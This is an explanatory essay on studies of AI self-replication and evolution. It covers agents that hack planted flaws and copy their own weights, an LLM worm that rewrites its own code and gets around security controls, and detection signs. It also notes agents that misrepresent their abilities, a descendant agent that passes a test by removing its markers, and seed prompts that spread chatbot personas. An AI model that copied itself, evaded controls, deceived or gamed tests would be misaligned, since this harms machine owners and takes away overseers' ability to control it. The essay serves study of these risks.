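| Model directing the attack | Weights it copied | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 (122 billion parameters) | Its own | 6–19% |
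| Qwen3.6 (27 billion parameters) | Its own | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen's | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen's | 81% |

The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* adds that Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, had managed only about 5%. It also explains that the researchers had GPT and Claude install another company's model, Qwen, as a stand-in because GPT and Claude run on their developers' servers and have no access to their own weights.

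Because of the substitution, the copy does not inherit the original model's ability to replicate. Claude Opus 4.6 produces a working copy 81% of the time, but the copy is a Qwen model, which succeeds at most 33% of the time. The chance of two successful steps in a row is therefore at most about 27% (0.81 × 0.33). From the second generation on, Qwen does all the copying, so the lineage's spread depends on Qwen's success rate.

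Palisade Research found that successful copies could attack further targets and produce more copies. Whether the chain grows depends on how many attempts each copy gets before someone removes it. At a success rate of 33%, a copy needs just over three attempts on average for R0 to exceed 1, and at 6% it needs about 17. Both figures assume that every target is as easy as the ones in the test.

Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, pointed out that real targets would be harder because the researchers had planted the flaws. He also said that malware has copied itself between machines for decades, and that as far as he knew nobody had yet done this with a locally run LLM outside the laboratory. The planted flaws make the success rates less reliable as forecasts, but the ranking of the models largely holds because they faced the same kinds of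 target. The flaws are a bigger problem for Palisade Research's public simulator, which, according to The Decoder, extrapolates what would happen if agents could hack and spread equally well in the real world.

*AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (Min, 2026) describes the study as the first known demonstration of its kind. Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using agents to automate familiar hacking techniques than about models escaping human control. If they are right, improvements would come mainly from criminals redesigning the agents, as with most computer worms, and less from natural selection.

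### A worm that plans each attack

A month later, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) described a worm that spread through a whole network. The team, led from the University of Toronto, built it around an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one data center graphics processor (GPU). They released the worm among 33 isolated virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and smart devices. Its goal was to take over as many machines as possible. Every machine had at least one planted weakness, and none had security software.

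The team ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each, without intervening. On average, the worm gained administrator control of 23.1 machines (70%) and started copies on 20.4 (62%). The longest line of descent averaged 5.1 generations and reached seven in two runs. Because the worm could edit its own program, the researchers checked the machines directly for running copies instead of relying on its logs.

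The worm identified the right weakness in 82% of attempts but took control in only 44%. In two thirds of the failed break-ins, it chose a suitable method but wrote faulty code. It still reached most of the network because other copies could retry the same machine, each with a fresh line of reasoning. Retries seem to have helped this worm more than they helped ClawWorm, for which some combinations of text and route failed every time.

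Once the worm controlled a machine, it started a copy there 88% of the time, in large part because of the scaffold. The model kept making errors when it installed the worm on a new machine by itself, so the researchers wrote dedicated functions for packaging, installing and launching a copy. The model handled cases where a machine did not behave as expected. This makes the system a cross between an ordinary worm, which runs fixed code, and an LLM agent.

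The main runs also did not test whether the worm could install its own model on a captured GPU. The researchers supplied all copies with a model from a shared pool so that they could run several networks at once on a limited number of GPUs. In a separate test, the worm installed its model on a captured GPU and launched a copy in 22 of 32 attempts.

Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the network was easier to cross than most real ones. Every machine was vulnerable and could reach every other. If only one machine in ten were vulnerable, a copy would have to examine ten on average to find one, and each examination requires many calls to the model. The experiment therefore measures how well the worm attacks a vulnerable machine, but provides little evidence about how long it would take to find one.

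### From data centers to television boxes

The Toronto worm needed expensive processors. Zhou and Freeman at Anthropic studied how far a replicator could get without them, testing different parts of the question on different equipment.

In the experiment with 15 television boxes, the 26-billion-parameter model produced 0.39 tokens a second, so a 300-word answer of about 400 tokens would take 17 minutes. Each box had 4 gigabytes of memory and ran two layers of the model, according to *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article by the Chinese outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). No agent copied anything in this experiment. The researchers divided up the model and installed it themselves, so they tested only whether such hardware can run a model.

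In a second test, a model with 9 billion parameters had to install another model of similar size and get it working on nine types of hardware. It succeeded on eight.

The third test came closest to a full cycle. The researchers set up eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices and asked models to spread an 8-billion-parameter model across them. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports that no other open-weight model in the test completed the cycle. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them.

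The emulated devices accepted commands without a login. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) also notes that the researchers had removed some security steps. For this reason, Zhou and Freeman call the result an upper bound on real-world success. GLM-5.2 itself needed more capacity than any of these devices had, so the researchers hosted it on another server.

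Critics focused on these simplifications. According to The Dispute Index, Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, argued that nothing in the experiments amounted to hacking, agency or self-replication, and that the researchers had designed the setup so that it would work. The AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Brandon Vigliarolo of The Register made similar objections. The Wharton professor Ethan Mollick instead saw the work as a reminder to watch for thresholds in ability.

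Kurtzer is right about self-replication in the strict sense, because the model that did the copying was not the model it copied, and small models failed when they had to direct the whole process. Switching off the server running GLM-5.2 would have stopped the spread, so the test does not support the warning that such a replicator would have no central point to shut off. That warning applies to a future version that carries its own directing model. Kurtzer is also right that entering a device that requires no login is hardly hacking.

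His complaint about agency matters less for spread. In the Palisade Research test, the agent copied its prompt along with the weights, so the goal people had given it passed to the next generation. A replicator inherits such a goal just as it inherits the rest of its scaffold, and doesn't need to form the goal itself. The smaller models failed, which shows that the setup wasn't easy enough for every model to succeed.

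*What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (Bonifacic, 2026) describes the threat as less novel than it seems. That is a fair description of the spread across badly secured devices, which Mirai achieved ten years ago without a model. However, an ordinary worm cannot work out how to install software on a kind of device its author never considered. The 9-billion-parameter model did this on eight types of hardware.

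Zhou and Freeman roughly estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2's performance by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. A small model that passed the same test would still have to get past logins and run on the devices it had captured.

| Study | Goal supplied | Weakness of the targets | Measure of success | Missing from a full cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Replicate yourself | Agent already had access | Copied model and scaffold answer requests | Break-in; further copying by the copy |
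| Palisade Research | Break in and replicate | Planted flaws in web applications | Model, scaffold and prompt installed on the target | Ordinary targets; for closed models, their own weights |
| Guan and colleagues | Take over as many machines as possible | At least one planted weakness each, no security software | Independent checks find a running copy | Active defenders; in the main runs, a model on captured hardware |
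| Zhou and Freeman | Spread a small model across a network | No login required | Copied model runs and the next round of copying starts | Directing model on the captured devices; real devices |

### Size and computing power

A larger model is usually a better attacker, but a smaller one can infect more machines because more machines can run it. Suppose that, of 1,000 reachable machines, 100 can run a model with 14 billion parameters and 10 can run one with 123 billion. At the success rates that Pan and colleagues measured for those sizes, 10% and 70%, the smaller model would infect 10 machines and the larger one 7.

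The shares of machines in this example are invented, and the success rates are changing quickly. In the Palisade Research test, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model did better than a slightly older Qwen model more than four times its size. Developers produced that improvement, so the best size for a replicator may depend more on what companies release than on selection among the copies.

Slow hardware also lengthens the generation time. Guan and colleagues report that their worm needed hundreds of model calls for each target. If it made 300 calls and wrote 500 tokens in each, the resulting 150,000 tokens would take about four and a half days at 0.39 tokens a second, not counting the time to read the results. A group of 15 boxes would then need more than two months to capture 15 others one by one and set up a second copy of the model. To double in days, as Zhou and Freeman expect, the replicator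 would need an attack that takes much less model output, for instance one that the model works out once and reuses on identical boxes. Such a replicator would behave like an ordinary worm most of the time and use its model only when it met something new.

Even on GPUs, the Toronto worm spread slowly compared with earlier worms. It took about five days to reach half the network, whereas Slammer infected most of the internet's vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Its longest lines of descent averaged 5.1 generations in a week, or about 1.4 days per generation. Early on, when simple epidemic models predict exponential growth, the number of infected machines grew roughly linearly. One possible reason is that the worm infected the easy machines first and its copies then spent their time on difficult ones, but a network of 33 machines is too small to show how the worm would spread in a large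 one.

Even a large number of cheap devices provides little computing power. Kimwolf, a network of hijacked devices, mostly cheap television boxes and routers, had more than two million members at its peak. Two million such boxes, in groups of 15, could run about 133,000 copies of the 26-billion-parameter model. 量子位 reports the researchers' estimate that these copies would produce 80,000 tokens a second in total, about as much as 40 of Nvidia's H100 data center chips. At the measured speed of 0.39 tokens a second per copy, the total would be only about 52,000. Either way, a criminal who wants computing power would do better to capture a few dozen good servers. The boxes are attractive to a replicator mainly because few people look after them.

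### Dependence on particular machines

Dividing a model among many devices makes each copy easier to break. If every box in a group of 15 holds a different part of the model, the copy stops when any one of them is unplugged or cleaned. If an infected box lasts 150 days on average, a group of 15 would last about 10 days (150 ÷ 15), unless other boxes held spare copies of the same parts. In the trade-off model, this multiplies *m*, the rate of removal unrelated to virulence, by 15. Spare copies of parts would lower that rate but require more boxes for each copy of the whole model, so a model small enough to run on one device has a large advantage.

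The boxes in the experiment shared a local network, but few households own 15 television boxes, so a real group would have to work across the internet. If each transfer between boxes took an extra 0.05 seconds, the model would take about 3.3 seconds per token instead of 2.6. That slowdown of roughly a quarter would be tolerable for a model already this slow, but every token would then depend on 15 separate internet connections.

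The Toronto worm depended on its hosts differently, because only five of the 33 machines counted as having a GPU. Copies on the others ran the worm's program and sent their queries to a machine that could run the model. Guan and colleagues argue that this design has no single point of failure, since copies can switch to another GPU machine if one disappears. This works only while another is available. If GPU machines were as easy to capture as the rest, the worm would control about 3.5 of the five. At the success rate from the separate test, its model would be running on two or three. Around 20 copies would depend on those machines and any the worm had captured elsewhere.

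A defender who cleaned the GPU machines first would therefore reduce the worm's ability to spread far more than one who cleaned the same number of machines at random. GPU machines are like the hubs in a contact network, except that they matter for their computing power rather than for how many other machines they reach. Their owners also have more reason to notice an infection, because GPUs are expensive and a running model keeps them busy, so a weight copy does the most harm to the hosts it most needs. None of the studies included owners who might react to a slow or overheated machine, so they don't estimate how quickly the worm would lose these hosts.

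### Visible traffic

Sending model weights is easier to notice than sending a prompt, which adds only a few kilobytes to traffic that an agent would send anyway. 量子位 reports that a model with several billion parameters still takes up several gigabytes after heavy compression, and that an internet provider could easily notice a television box suddenly moving that much data. Over a home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second, a 4-gigabyte model takes about 27 minutes to send and a 52-gigabyte model nearly six hours. Because the generation time is measured in days, the longer upload slows a larger model's spread only slightly. The main disadvantage of a larger model is that defenders can detect the transfer more easily.

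The Toronto worm's behavior was also conspicuous. Its attacks differed from one machine to the next, but all copies communicated in similar ways and systematically reused stolen passwords. Guan and colleagues had deliberately left out anything that would hide the worm, and they warn that these signs are specific to their prototype. The signs came mostly from the scaffold that all copies shared. If defenders used them to find and remove copies, they would be selecting among scaffolds, and the model a copy used would have little effect on whether it was removed.

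### Adaptation by reasoning

Earlier worms needed a programmer to give them new methods, but the Toronto worm worked out an attack for each machine and changed its plan when the first attempt failed. The researchers also added three machines with flaws that had become public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The worm looked up published descriptions of these flaws and took control in 41 of 67 attempts (61%), without needing changes to the model's weights or its general method.

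The same replicator could solve each new problem it met, as a person can put on a coat in winter without any change in their genes. Its copies would keep appearing on machines that had resisted them, and a new method of attack would soon follow each patch, even if no variant had replaced another. An observer who saw only these results might mistake them for evolution.

In the Toronto network, copies shared the passwords they found, so a password found by one copy could help others that were not its descendants. The copies also divided up the targets and skipped machines that another copy had already taken. This makes the swarm more efficient, but it removes the competition for hosts that would let a better variant displace a worse one.

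In a further Anthropic test, agents inherited written advice from earlier ones. 量子位 reports that every later generation did better than the first, with success rates of at least 61%. Letting the small model ask a much stronger one, Claude Opus 4.8, for advice did not help, apparently because the small model understood its problems too poorly to ask useful questions. A record of earlier failures may help a weak replicator more than access to a better model, and the replicator can pass that record on to its copies.

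Reasoning can also weaken selection for inherited improvements. Suppose one variant carries a note on how to install itself on a certain device, while another spends an hour working this out each time. With a generation time of 1.4 days, the note shortens a generation by only 3%. The note would help a model far more if the model usually failed without it. Inherited improvements should therefore matter most for small models on cheap devices, and less for capable models that can work out the answer again.

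On several occasions, the Toronto worm rewrote parts of its own program after a failed attempt or to get around a security control, without being told to improve itself. These edits introduced variation in the scaffold that its descendants could inherit. However, the reported success rates combine edited and unedited copies, so they do not show whether the edited ones produced more copies than the others.

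## Whether copied AI systems would evolve: the dispute and the first experiments

The Toronto worm rewrote parts of its own program, and its descendants could inherit the edits. Whether such changes would add up to evolution is part of a wider dispute about AI. Both sides accept that natural selection can act on software, and that it would be dangerous among AI systems that copied themselves without human control. They disagree about how close the world is to that situation, and about what selection does while people still choose which systems to copy.

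### Would selection make AI selfish?

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks made the pessimistic case in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). He argued that Lewontin's three conditions will hold because there will be many AI systems, they will differ, and developers will keep and copy some of their features more than others. He also argued that evolution usually produces selfish organisms, and that altruism arises only in special circumstances, such as between relatives. He therefore expected competition between companies and between countries to favor AI systems that deceive people and seek power.

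In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), the philosopher Maarten Boudry accepts that natural selection works in software just as it does in living things, and that it is a proven way of producing selfish and aggressive creatures. But he and Simon Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025) that Lewontin's conditions are too weak to support Hendrycks's conclusion. They borrow a scheme from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats evolution as more or less Darwinian depending on factors such as how accurate copying is, whether small changes have small effects, and how much success depends on luck. By these measures, most computer viruses are only marginally Darwinian because their copies don't vary, and so is AI development because companies borrow from one another and engineers make large, planned changes.

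Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, reaches a similar view of competition between AI companies. He treats each trained model as an organism and its training as growth. Models form a Darwinian population if they differ, new ones inherit much from older ones, and developers build more often on the successful ones. But his predictions about where selection leads can fail if a model's success depends heavily on its rivals, its tasks change quickly, or engineers change their goals. He thinks his assumptions suit small laboratory populations better than the commercial market.

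The word "selfish" causes some of the disagreement. In Richard Dawkins's sense, a gene is selfish if its effects lead to more copies of it, even if it has no aims. Genes for a spaniel's floppy ears are selfish in this sense because people breed dogs they find cute, but Boudry and Friederich point out that this gives no reason to expect a selfish dog. A replicator can still do harm without aims. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, gives the example of the rabies virus, which manipulates mammals without any intelligence. Ramsey and Tao titled a 2026 paper *Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous*, yet Pilgrim and colleagues count them among those who warn of uncontrolled evolution.

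### Who decides what gets copied

If people control reproduction, selection favors whatever traits they want. Breeders have made many dogs meek by killing aggressive ones or preventing them from breeding, and they have made some fighting dogs vicious. Boudry and Friederich call AI domesticated in this sense, but domesticated AI is not necessarily safe. An army that selected AI systems for killing would also be domesticating them. Müller and colleagues make much the same distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios.

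Müller and colleagues nevertheless find the comparison with farm animals too reassuring. They argue that nobody controls the breeding, because anyone can copy and modify an open-weight model, and users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions survive. Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that crops and dogs also had thousands of independent breeders, who took them in many directions. Müller and colleagues add that online platforms may favor AI systems that go viral or evade filters, even if the developers selected for docility. Boudry answers that people who want such systems are still breeders, though bad ones.

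That answer works when people make copies because they like the result. It doesn't cover a self-replicating prompt that survives in an inbox because a filter missed it, since nobody chose that prompt and the filter's designer wanted no copies. Boudry and Friederich call AI feral when people don't control its reproduction, so by their test the prompt is feral as soon as agents pass it on without human approval. Boudry agrees with Müller and colleagues that trying to eradicate feral AI would select for copies that are harder to eradicate. The two sides therefore make the same prediction about prompts and worms that copy themselves, provided that the copies vary in ways their descendants inherit.

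They disagree more sharply about control. Farmers bred animals for traits such as the taste of their milk, which had no effect on how easy the animals were to manage. But developers select AI for cognitive ability, which Müller and colleagues think will help it escape control. Boudry points to chess programs, which far outplay the best humans and are no harder to control than they used to be. The example shows that ability in one domain need not come with a drive to escape. But a chess program can only choose moves, and Boudry and Friederich themselves note that it has no conception of what it is or how it affects the world. An agent that can run code and copy files has far more ways to use its ability to resist control.

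### Deception and the limits of testing

Müller and colleagues also argue that models already deceive people, which makes it harder for developers to tell which ones are safe. Boudry thinks most of this behavior comes from models continuing a story, just as a model placed in a romance novel will declare its love. For deception to have evolved, deceptive agents would have had to outcompete honest ones over many generations. He believes the opposite happens, because companies retrain models that deceive. Boudry and Friederich add that an agent must already be selfish to hide selfish aims from the people selecting it, so hiding them cannot explain how the selfishness arose.

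However, companies can only retrain a model to remove deception they detect. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, point out that developers have to judge complex systems by their behavior, which makes rare failures hard to find. If a system fails dangerously once in 10,000 uses, a test of 1,000 uses will miss the problem about 90% of the time (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90). A million uses would produce about 100 failures.

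Selection can produce results nobody wanted even while people control it. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a program in which coding agents modify their own code, and those that do well on programming tests get to produce more offspring. Müller and colleagues see it as a step toward the ecosystem scenario, whereas Boudry stresses that people chose the tests. Both descriptions are compatible with a case that Lo and Zhao (2026) report in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*. No agent had escaped, but a descendant agent got a perfect score on a test for made-up tool use by removing the markers that the test relied on.

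### How close is the ecosystem scenario?

In April 2026 Müller and colleagues warned that evolvable AI might be nearing a "Wuhan moment". Boudry objected that the coronavirus came from a lineage that had long been spreading among animals, whereas people have controlled AI throughout its history. In a PNAS commentary that July, he again said they overstated how near the danger is. Müller and colleagues replied that they had meant a different similarity: before COVID-19, scientists already knew how new pandemics could start, and stricter rules could have made one less likely.

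The reply cites the self-copying experiments by Pan and colleagues and by Palisade Research as evidence that the transition has become possible. Those experiments showed that agents can copy models and scaffolds under favorable conditions, but did not test whether some copies differ from others and leave more descendants. Müller and colleagues accept that the ability to self-copy did not itself evolve.

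Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest inspecting systems instead of arguing about how near evolvable AI is. They would check whether a system can create new instances of itself, whether changes to its prompts, memory or code persist, whether something produces variation, whether pressures favor some variants, and whether it can reach tools and outside resources. The Toronto worm had most of these properties, but nobody measured whether its edited copies left more descendants.

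Boudry himself thinks that some AI systems will probably go feral one day, by accident or because someone releases them. He expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which neither side wins for good. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, which holds that uncertainty is no excuse for delaying measures against serious or irreversible harm. The principle is a reason to act early, but it doesn't make the ecosystem scenario more likely.

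### Parasites in Tierra

Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray created around 1990, is the classic demonstration of ecosystem evolution in software. Ray wrote a self-copying program of 80 instructions and released it into a closed block of computer memory. Each program received small amounts of processor time and needed free memory for its offspring. Tierra introduced random changes, and when memory filled up, a routine called the reaper deleted programs, starting mostly with the oldest and those that made many errors. Ray set no goal for the programs, so they succeeded only by leaving copies.

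Soon, programs of 45 instructions appeared that lacked the code for copying. They ran a neighbor's copying code instead, and they could reproduce faster because they were shorter. These parasites depended on their hosts, so they became rarer when the hosts did. Resistant hosts evolved, followed by hyperparasites, which took over a parasite's processor time and used it to copy themselves. Later, some programs could reproduce only in groups, and cheats appeared that exploited the groups.

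Tierra supports Müller and colleagues' claim that parasitism can arise without a designer. But Ray made evolution easier by inventing a machine language that tolerated random changes much better than ordinary machine code. He also let any program read and run any other's code.

A self-replicating prompt has no copying machinery of its own, so by Tierra's standard it is a parasite from the start. It uses the host's model and scaffold, just as the 45-instruction programs used a neighbor's code. A closer match for what evolved in Tierra would be a text with no copying instruction, which spreads because another text leads agents to forward everything they receive. The laboratory tests of prompts would not have found such a text, since each tracked only the text that the researchers had released.

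### Self-copying text that nobody wrote

Ray began with a program that could already copy itself. Stenzel and colleagues tested whether self-copying text would arise among language models that read only model output. They ran each of three small models on its own output 15 times and waited for the same text to recur at least four times at regular intervals. This took a median of 13 steps for a model with 0.5 billion parameters and 21 for one with 1.1 billion. Mistral, with 7 billion, took 191 steps on average.

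Each of these runs contained only one text at a time, so variants could not compete and natural selection could not act. The texts became repetitive because each model kept steering whatever it read toward the same few phrases. A self-replicating prompt could originate this way.

In other runs, the models took turns rewriting texts in a small shared pool. Pools that began in several languages soon contained only English. One pool began with three passages from the Declaration of Human Rights. By the end, more than 900 messages later, the models were writing about an error in a web page's code.

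English took over because the 1.1-billion-parameter model answered everything in English. Mistral replied in whatever language it received, so it gave English texts no advantage. One biased copier was enough to change the whole pool. In a network of agents, a trait might likewise become common just because a popular model tends to write that way.

### How much copying error a lineage can bear

Even an advantageous trait disappears if too few copies keep it. The limit is known as the *error threshold*, which the chemist Manfred Eigen derived in 1971 for self-copying molecules. Suppose that one variant leaves σ (sigma) times as many copies as its competitors, and that a share Q of its copies keep the feature responsible. While the variant is rare, its numbers relative to its competitors multiply by σQ in each generation, so selection can maintain it only if

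σQ > 1

This condition can be stricter than the one for survival. Suppose an agent infected with the better variant passes it to ten others, and an agent infected with a plainer variant passes that to eight, so σ is 1.25. If 70% of the better variant's copies keep the feature that helps it spread, it produces seven intact copies per host, far more than it needs to survive alone. But the plainer variant produces eight and takes over, so an outbreak can grow quickly while losing the feature that made its first version spread best.

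Above the threshold, selection maintains the variant but doesn't make it universal. If faulty copies never regain the feature, the variant's share of the population settles at (σQ − 1)/(σ − 1). With σ at 1.5, that share is 70% if nine in ten copies keep the feature and 10% if seven in ten do. The variant disappears if fewer than two thirds of copies keep the feature.

The threshold also limits how complicated a useful feature can be. If it depends on L separate parts, and each part goes wrong with probability u, then Q is (1 − u)ᴸ, and the condition becomes approximately

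L < ln σ / u

With σ at 1.5 and an error rate of 1% per part, selection can maintain a feature with up to about 40 parts. Raising σ to 4 increases that limit to about 138, while keeping σ at 1.5 and cutting the error rate to 0.1% increases it to about 405. A replicator with many essential steps therefore gains more from accurate copying than from a moderate increase in its advantage.

Files and model weights easily meet the condition σQ > 1 whenever they have any real advantage, because computers normally copy them exactly. Even animal and plant cells make at most about one lasting error per ten billion DNA base pairs copied, according to a figure Boudry and Friederich cite. But exact copying leaves too little variation for selection to act on. Prompts that agents reword are closer to failing the condition. In ClawWorm's direct messages, 74% of hops succeeded. If all the failures had been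 copying errors, a variant would have needed an advantage of about 35% to persist (1/0.74 ≈ 1.35). Some failures surely had other causes, so the real requirement is lower.

The formula for L assumes that parts fail independently and that later copies never repair them. But a language model can reword an instruction completely without changing its effect, or fill in a predictable missing step. This lets a lineage survive more copying errors. If the model repairs every text in the same way, however, it also erases the differences between variants, as it did with the languages in Stenzel and colleagues' pools. The copies then become more alike, but no closer to their own parents than to other variants' parents, so selection has no inherited differences to act on.

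### Selection in a market for arithmetic

Pilgrim and colleagues showed that prompts can carry enough inherited variation for selection to act on when the copying is reliable. They ran each of three conditions ten times, with 20 agents using Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 25 rounds. In the two market conditions, each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer to an arithmetic problem. One market fined agents 500 for a wrong answer, and the other charged them 1 for every token they wrote. The experimenters' software removed agents whose balance fell below zero and replaced them with agents given rewritten versions of prompts from the five most profitable survivors.

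To break even, an agent therefore had to be right 80% of the time in the first market and write no more than 100 tokens per answer in the second. At the start, the average agent met neither requirement.

| | Accuracy market | Token market | Neutral condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, first to last round | 37% to 94% | 37% to 10% | 38% to 67% |
| Tokens per answer, first to last round | 312 to 443 | 309 to 160 | 310 to 383 |
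| Agents replaced per round | 0.74 | 1.99 | 2 |
| Founding agents with descendants in the last round (of 20) | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |

In the neutral condition, where removal was random, accuracy rose about half as much as in the accuracy market, perhaps by chance or because of some tendency in the rewriting model. A safer measure of selection in the accuracy market is therefore the difference between its final accuracy, 94%, and the neutral condition's, 67%, which was statistically significant. The accuracy market's higher token use was not clearly different from the neutral condition's.

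The evidence from the token market is stronger because selection there moved the population in the opposite direction from any such habit. The market also replaced agents about as often as the neutral condition did, but far fewer founding lineages survived. In eight of ten runs, every agent at the end descended from a single founder. These agents' prompts contained phrases such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory".

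Accuracy collapsed in the token market, even though the market never rewarded a wrong answer, because accuracy and token use are *correlated traits*, which share a cause, so selection on one also changes the other. Models are better at arithmetic when they write out the steps, so when the market removed agents for writing a lot, it also removed most of the accurate ones. The correlation between the two traits was 0.82 across all 1,751 agents. It was about as strong in the neutral condition, so it came from the model and did not depend on the market.

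If selection changes one trait by ΔX, a correlated trait changes by about bΔX, where b is the slope linking inherited differences in the two. Accuracy fell by 0.18 percentage points for each token saved in the token market and rose by 0.44 points for each token added in the accuracy market. The slope was smaller in the token market, probably because accuracy was already low and could not fall below zero. Knowing that two traits are correlated may therefore be enough to predict the direction of an unwanted change, but not its size.

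The researchers' software, not the agents, did all the copying in this experiment. An agent could leave more descendants only by being profitable. It could not steal, interfere with a rival or send its prompt elsewhere, so parasites could not have arisen as they did in Tierra. The experiment is a breeder scenario in which the breeder is software, and it shows that even this kind of selection can produce a result nobody chose.

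Pilgrim and colleagues also describe two earlier experiments that had no such control. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) let the more successful half of a group of agents survive and advise new ones over ten generations. Cooperation increased among agents that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and decreased among those that used GPT-4o, but without a neutral condition, the models' existing tendencies could explain some of the change. Ying and colleagues (2026) had agents bid for contracts and rewrite their own instructions after each experience. The agents learned to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts. This fits Müller and colleagues' expectation that competition encourages deception, but the agents changed by rewriting their own instructions, so the result did not require deceptive lineages to replace honest ones.

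### When agents can redesign themselves

Natural selection might hardly matter if agents can improve themselves. Boudry and Friederich argue this about very capable AI, which they expect would plan its own development instead of going through blind trial and error. Lo and Zhao compared the speed of self-improvement and natural selection in a mathematical model.

Agents in the model choose between two actions. In each generation only one of them succeeds, and agents that chose the other leave no offspring. If action A succeeds with probability p, a lineage grows fastest when a share p of its members choose A, because a lineage that puts everyone on one action will eventually be wiped out. If the share is f instead, the lineage loses growth at an average rate of

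D = p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − f)]

Lo and Zhao let p change from 0.4 to 0.6. One agent in 10,000 already belongs to a lineage suited to the new conditions, while the others still behave as if p were 0.4. D is then about 0.081 for the majority, so the rare lineage grows by roughly 8% per generation relative to the majority.

With Darwinian adaptation, no lineage changes its behavior, and the population improves only as the rare lineage spreads. Removing 99% of the initial growth loss takes about 145 generations. The lineage starts at one in 10,000 and needs about 114 of those generations (ln 10,000 ÷ 0.081) to become as numerous as the rest.

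With Lamarckian adaptation, named after the biologist who thought organisms pass on traits they acquire during life, the majority also learns. Each generation closes 10% of the remaining gap between its behavior and the best behavior, then passes on the improvement. The growth loss is roughly proportional to the square of the gap, so cutting the loss to about a hundredth requires shrinking the gap to a tenth, which takes about 22 generations (0.9²² ≈ 0.1).

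With agent-directed adaptation, agents also try out changes before they learn. One trial per generation, which closes up to half of the remaining gap, cuts the time to 6.2 generations, and keeping the best of ten trials cuts it to 3.9.

At 1.4 days per generation, as in the Toronto network, the first three figures would be about 200 days, 31 days and 9 days. If defenders changed their methods every two months, selection alone would never adapt in time, while agents that tested their own changes would adapt with weeks left before the next change. The parameters are only illustrative, but the example shows why the slowness of natural selection offers little protection if replicators can also learn.

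Selection still matters for replicators that cannot learn or learn very slowly. In this example, inherited learning beats selection in the long run only if it closes at least 7.8% of the gap per generation. A text that agents copy word for word closes none of the gap, and neither does a copy of a model's weights with a fixed scaffold.

It also matters when agents improve toward the wrong target. Suppose the best value is 0.6 but the agents' test leads them to aim for 0.55. They reach 0.55 quickly and stop there, and more trials only get them there sooner. A lineage at 0.6 will eventually replace them, but because D is now only about 0.005, a lineage that starts as one in 10,000 would need about 1,800 generations to match their numbers.

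Lo and Zhao treat this as a slow but useful correction, because success in their model's environment represents what the developers intended. Among self-replicating agents, selection could work against the developers. An agent may redesign itself to do its owner's task better, while selection favors whatever leaves more copies. If nearly the same behavior serves both the task and copying, selection will take a long time to shift agents away from the task. If doing the task well means making far fewer copies, agents that neglect it could become common quickly, however good the others are at improving themselves.

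The model's assumptions favor self-improvement. It has no mutation, every trial moves toward the target, and an outside evaluator always identifies the best one. Real edits are less reliable. The Toronto worm often wrote faulty code for its attacks, and its edits to its own program could go wrong in the same way. An agent that tests its edits before passing them on can discard the bad ones. If it doesn't test them, the bad edits will disappear only as the copies carrying them fail to spread.

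## Spread observed outside the laboratory

In the experiments described so far, researchers released the first copy and knew where to look for the rest. Outside the laboratory, people usually notice an odd pattern and then try to reconstruct how it spread. In the most discussed early case, which involved people as much as models, ChatGPT users began posting manifestos in the spring of 2025 in which their chatbots announced that they had awakened. The users also posted short prompts for bringing out a similar character in someone else's chatbot.

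### How Lopez gathered her cases

In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Adele Lopez (2025) called these characters spiral personas after their favorite symbol. She searched Reddit and a few other websites by hand, looking at "hundreds if not thousands" of accounts that might belong to affected users. She used no AI tools because a model might sabotage the search.

The accounts suggested a typical course. In April a user reports that ChatGPT has awakened, and in May the user introduces the persona on Reddit. By June the two have a joint project, such as founding a forum, campaigning for AI rights, or writing "seeds" (prompts that bring out such personas) and "spores" (stored descriptions that restore a particular persona). By July the model may be writing nearly all of the user's comments. The timing varied a lot, and Lopez chose this order partly to tell a clear story.

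Seeds are the part that could replicate. Lopez tried a few on GPT-5, and about half the time they produced the right kind of persona. This is the closest thing to a measured transmission rate, but it comes from a handful of trials that she judged herself. She also reports no comparison with an ordinary conversation about mysticism, which might have had the same effect.

Lopez gives no total of confirmed cases and had no list of all users from which to draw a fair sample, so her search shows that the personas existed and what they looked like, but not how common they were. If 2,000 accounts had all been real cases, they would be about one in 95,000 of the 190 million daily ChatGPT users she cites. The true share could be much higher, because people who talk to a persona only in private don't appear on Reddit.

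The method also affects which features look typical. Lopez notes that certain alchemical symbols are a good sign of a spiral persona. If a searcher uses those symbols to find cases, nearly every case will have them, no matter how many similar personas lack them. The risk factors she lists include heavy drug use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism, but without a comparison group of people who post about AI, it is hard to know whether affected users were unusual in these ways.

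### Douglas's four predictions

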